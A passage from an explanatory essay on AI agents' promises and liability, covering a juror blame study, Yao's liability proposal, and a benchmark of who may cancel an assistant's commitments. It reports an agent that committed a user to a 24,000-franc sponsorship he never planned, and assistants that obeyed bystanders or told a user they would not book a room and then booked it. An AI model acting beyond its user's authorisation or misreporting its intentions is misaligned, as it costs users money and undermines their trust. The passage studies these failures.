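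Of the 190 jurors in the main analysis, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them had at first assigned 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%, leaving none for the AI.

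The victim or user took on some of the AI's share of the blame in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. We would expect some of this if jurors simply scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 answers where Nguyen and colleagues could check this, the victim or user received more than a proportional share. The cases didn't involve promises, but a juror might similarly decide that Ana should have known better than to rely on a chatbot.

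### The illusion of a shared plan

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way to divide liability that starts from Bratman's account of acting together. Yao thinks today's AI systems don't meet Bratman's conditions, because they can't share intentions, have normative commitments or take part in common knowledge. But they adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of it over a long exchange, which creates a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Users come to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague, and stop checking its work.

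Yao uses Bratman's conditions to identify what kind of failure occurred when something goes wrong. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He and the agent had the same goal, but his plan had never included a sponsorship, so their plans didn't interlock. Yao compares him to a client who tells an independent contractor what to achieve but not how, and who is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.

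The duty would fall mainly on the developer or whoever deployed the agent. They would have to make it ask for confirmation before risky steps, show how uncertain its advice is, check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If an agent starts pursuing a goal of its own, the developer would be strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness. Users would share the fault if they had knowingly given the agent unrestricted control over money, or if they were professionals who ignored clear warnings. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already stops developers and users from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

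This fits Bratman's view that partners' obligations come from outside the shared intention, because here they come from the law. It also avoids Löhr's dilemma, since a court can decide who pays without deciding whether the agent really promised anything. But tort law deals with wrongful harm, and contract law usually covers broken promises, so Ana might have no claim in tort for late accounts. The same logs would still help her show what the agent had undertaken to do.

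The proposal is also untested. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to clicking "confirm" and that the company most likely to be sued also controls the evidence. Courts could respond by treating missing records as evidence against the company that should have kept them.

### Who can cancel an agent's promise?

An agent can also break a promise because it misunderstands who may cancel the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated office chats where many people give instructions to the same assistant. For example, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room called Maple once an agenda is final, and it agrees. Later her colleague Bob writes "don't book Maple".

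On their definition, a person has standing over a promise if the agent owes it to her, if the person it is owed to has named her to decide about it, or if the operator's policy lets her cancel it. Being Alice's manager isn't enough by itself. This is narrower than standing in Gilbert's sense, since it covers only releasing the agent from the promise. But Alice can cancel the promise alone, unlike a party to a joint commitment.

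The researchers built fifteen situations. In some, Alice, her chosen delegate, a colleague, her manager or a bot cancels the request. The people cancel either directly or with a hint. In others, someone reports that Alice has cancelled, or claims the task is impossible, and the assistant should check. In one, Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead. In another, nobody cancels. Combining the fifteen situations with two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of task and three sets of wording gave 1,440 episodes. The results come from the 1,080 episodes that the researchers hadn't used to tune their prompts.

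An assistant can make the error of dropping a promise because someone without the authority to cancel it said to, or of carrying one out after someone with that authority has cancelled it. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the first error but always make the second. The written policy was one paragraph explaining who may cancel a request, with an instruction to check with the requester if anyone else tried to. The table shows how often six models made each error.

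| | Dropped without asking, no policy | Same, with policy | Carried out after release, no policy | Same, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 18% | 13% | 67% | 62% |
| **Gemma-4-12B** | 19% | 5% | 53% | 43% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 61% | 56% | 32% | 25% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 58% | 24% | 21% | 49% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 64% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 28% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the dropped promises were forgotten. Without a policy, Llama failed to keep 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% doesn't show that it was obeying bystanders.

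The two smallest Qwen and Gemma models mostly lost track of cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B would tell Alice it understood and wouldn't book the room, then book it a few messages later when the agenda was final. The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of what people had said but gave too much weight to direct requests. Without a policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of cases when a colleague like Bob directly told them to. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague said to go ahead after all, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the colleague at least two-thirds of the time.

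The policy greatly reduced how often the larger models wrongly dropped promises, but it did little to stop the smaller ones from carrying out promises they had been released from. Telling the models whom they owed the promise to, but not whether it still stood, sometimes made them carry out released promises more often. Gemma's rate of doing so rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the note still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the researchers added the promise's current status, the rate fell to 32%.

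### Letting the agent keep a ledger

A deployed assistant has nobody to supply such notes, so Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep their own ledger. The researchers wrote the first entry, which recorded the promise and the person it was owed to. The assistant then had to update the ledger, which it saw again after every message. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out promises it had been released from.

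The next table shows strict accuracy, which required the assistant to handle a promise correctly and, in some situations, also to tell the requester why it had dropped the promise.

| | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| **Gemma-4-12B** | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
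| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

GPT-6 Luna gained the most from adding the ledger to the policy, rising from 49% to 83%. It had learned from the policy whose word counted, but the policy also led it to carry out more promises it had been released from. With the ledger, with or without the policy, it carried out none of these. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

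The ledger helped little without the policy. When someone without standing cancelled a promise, the assistant recorded a valid release 42% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. It then acted on that false record, so some models wrongly dropped more promises than before. An agent's own ledger is therefore poor evidence of what it owed, and Yao's courts would also need the original messages.

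### Answerability or good bookkeeping?

The assistant with both aids does some of what an answerable partner would do. It checks with Alice before dropping her request on Bob's word, and it is more likely to tell her when her delegate has cancelled. It gives her a say that it doesn't give Bob. But much of this depends on a paragraph that the operator wrote and could delete.

The experiment doesn't test what happens after a breach. Alice never rebukes the assistant, demands that it make good or receives compensation. Cranefield and Oren describe the political scientist Jonathan Fox's distinction between transparency and accountability. An institution that only publishes information is transparent. It becomes accountable in a soft sense once people can demand answers from it, and in a hard sense once they can also impose sanctions or obtain compensation. The ledger provides the information,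 but someone else has to provide the means of demanding answers, imposing sanctions and obtaining compensation.

Keeping a record of commitments is still useful, because many of the failures came from confusion about who had cancelled what, and blaming an agent that can't keep track of that wouldn't help it. If the operator also guarantees the agent's promises, Alice has a record of what she was promised and someone who is responsible if she doesn't get it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that because machines can't be responsible, there are limits on when their output can give us reasons for belief. But a long record of kept promises can give Alice a reason to expect the room, whether or not the assistant could answer for failing to book it.

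Alice has no assurance that the assistant would keep its commitment if it were tempted to break it. In this case, it had nothing to gain by leaving the room unbooked. A ledger entry is only a line in a prompt, like the assigned announcements that most models largely ignored in the games described earlier. Researchers could test this by offering the assistant a higher score for a job that conflicts with Alice's. They could then have either Alice or Bob complain about the broken promise, and see whether only Alice's complaint makes the assistant more likely to keep its next promise. If so, her standing would be affecting the assistant's behaviour in something like the way it affects a person's.

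Alice also loses out when the harm is small. She might claim $200 for a ruined meeting, but she won't pursue the operator over ten minutes spent looking for another room. If nobody claims for such breaches, the operator has little reason to prevent them. A human partner who dislikes being in the wrong will often make up for a small breach without being asked.
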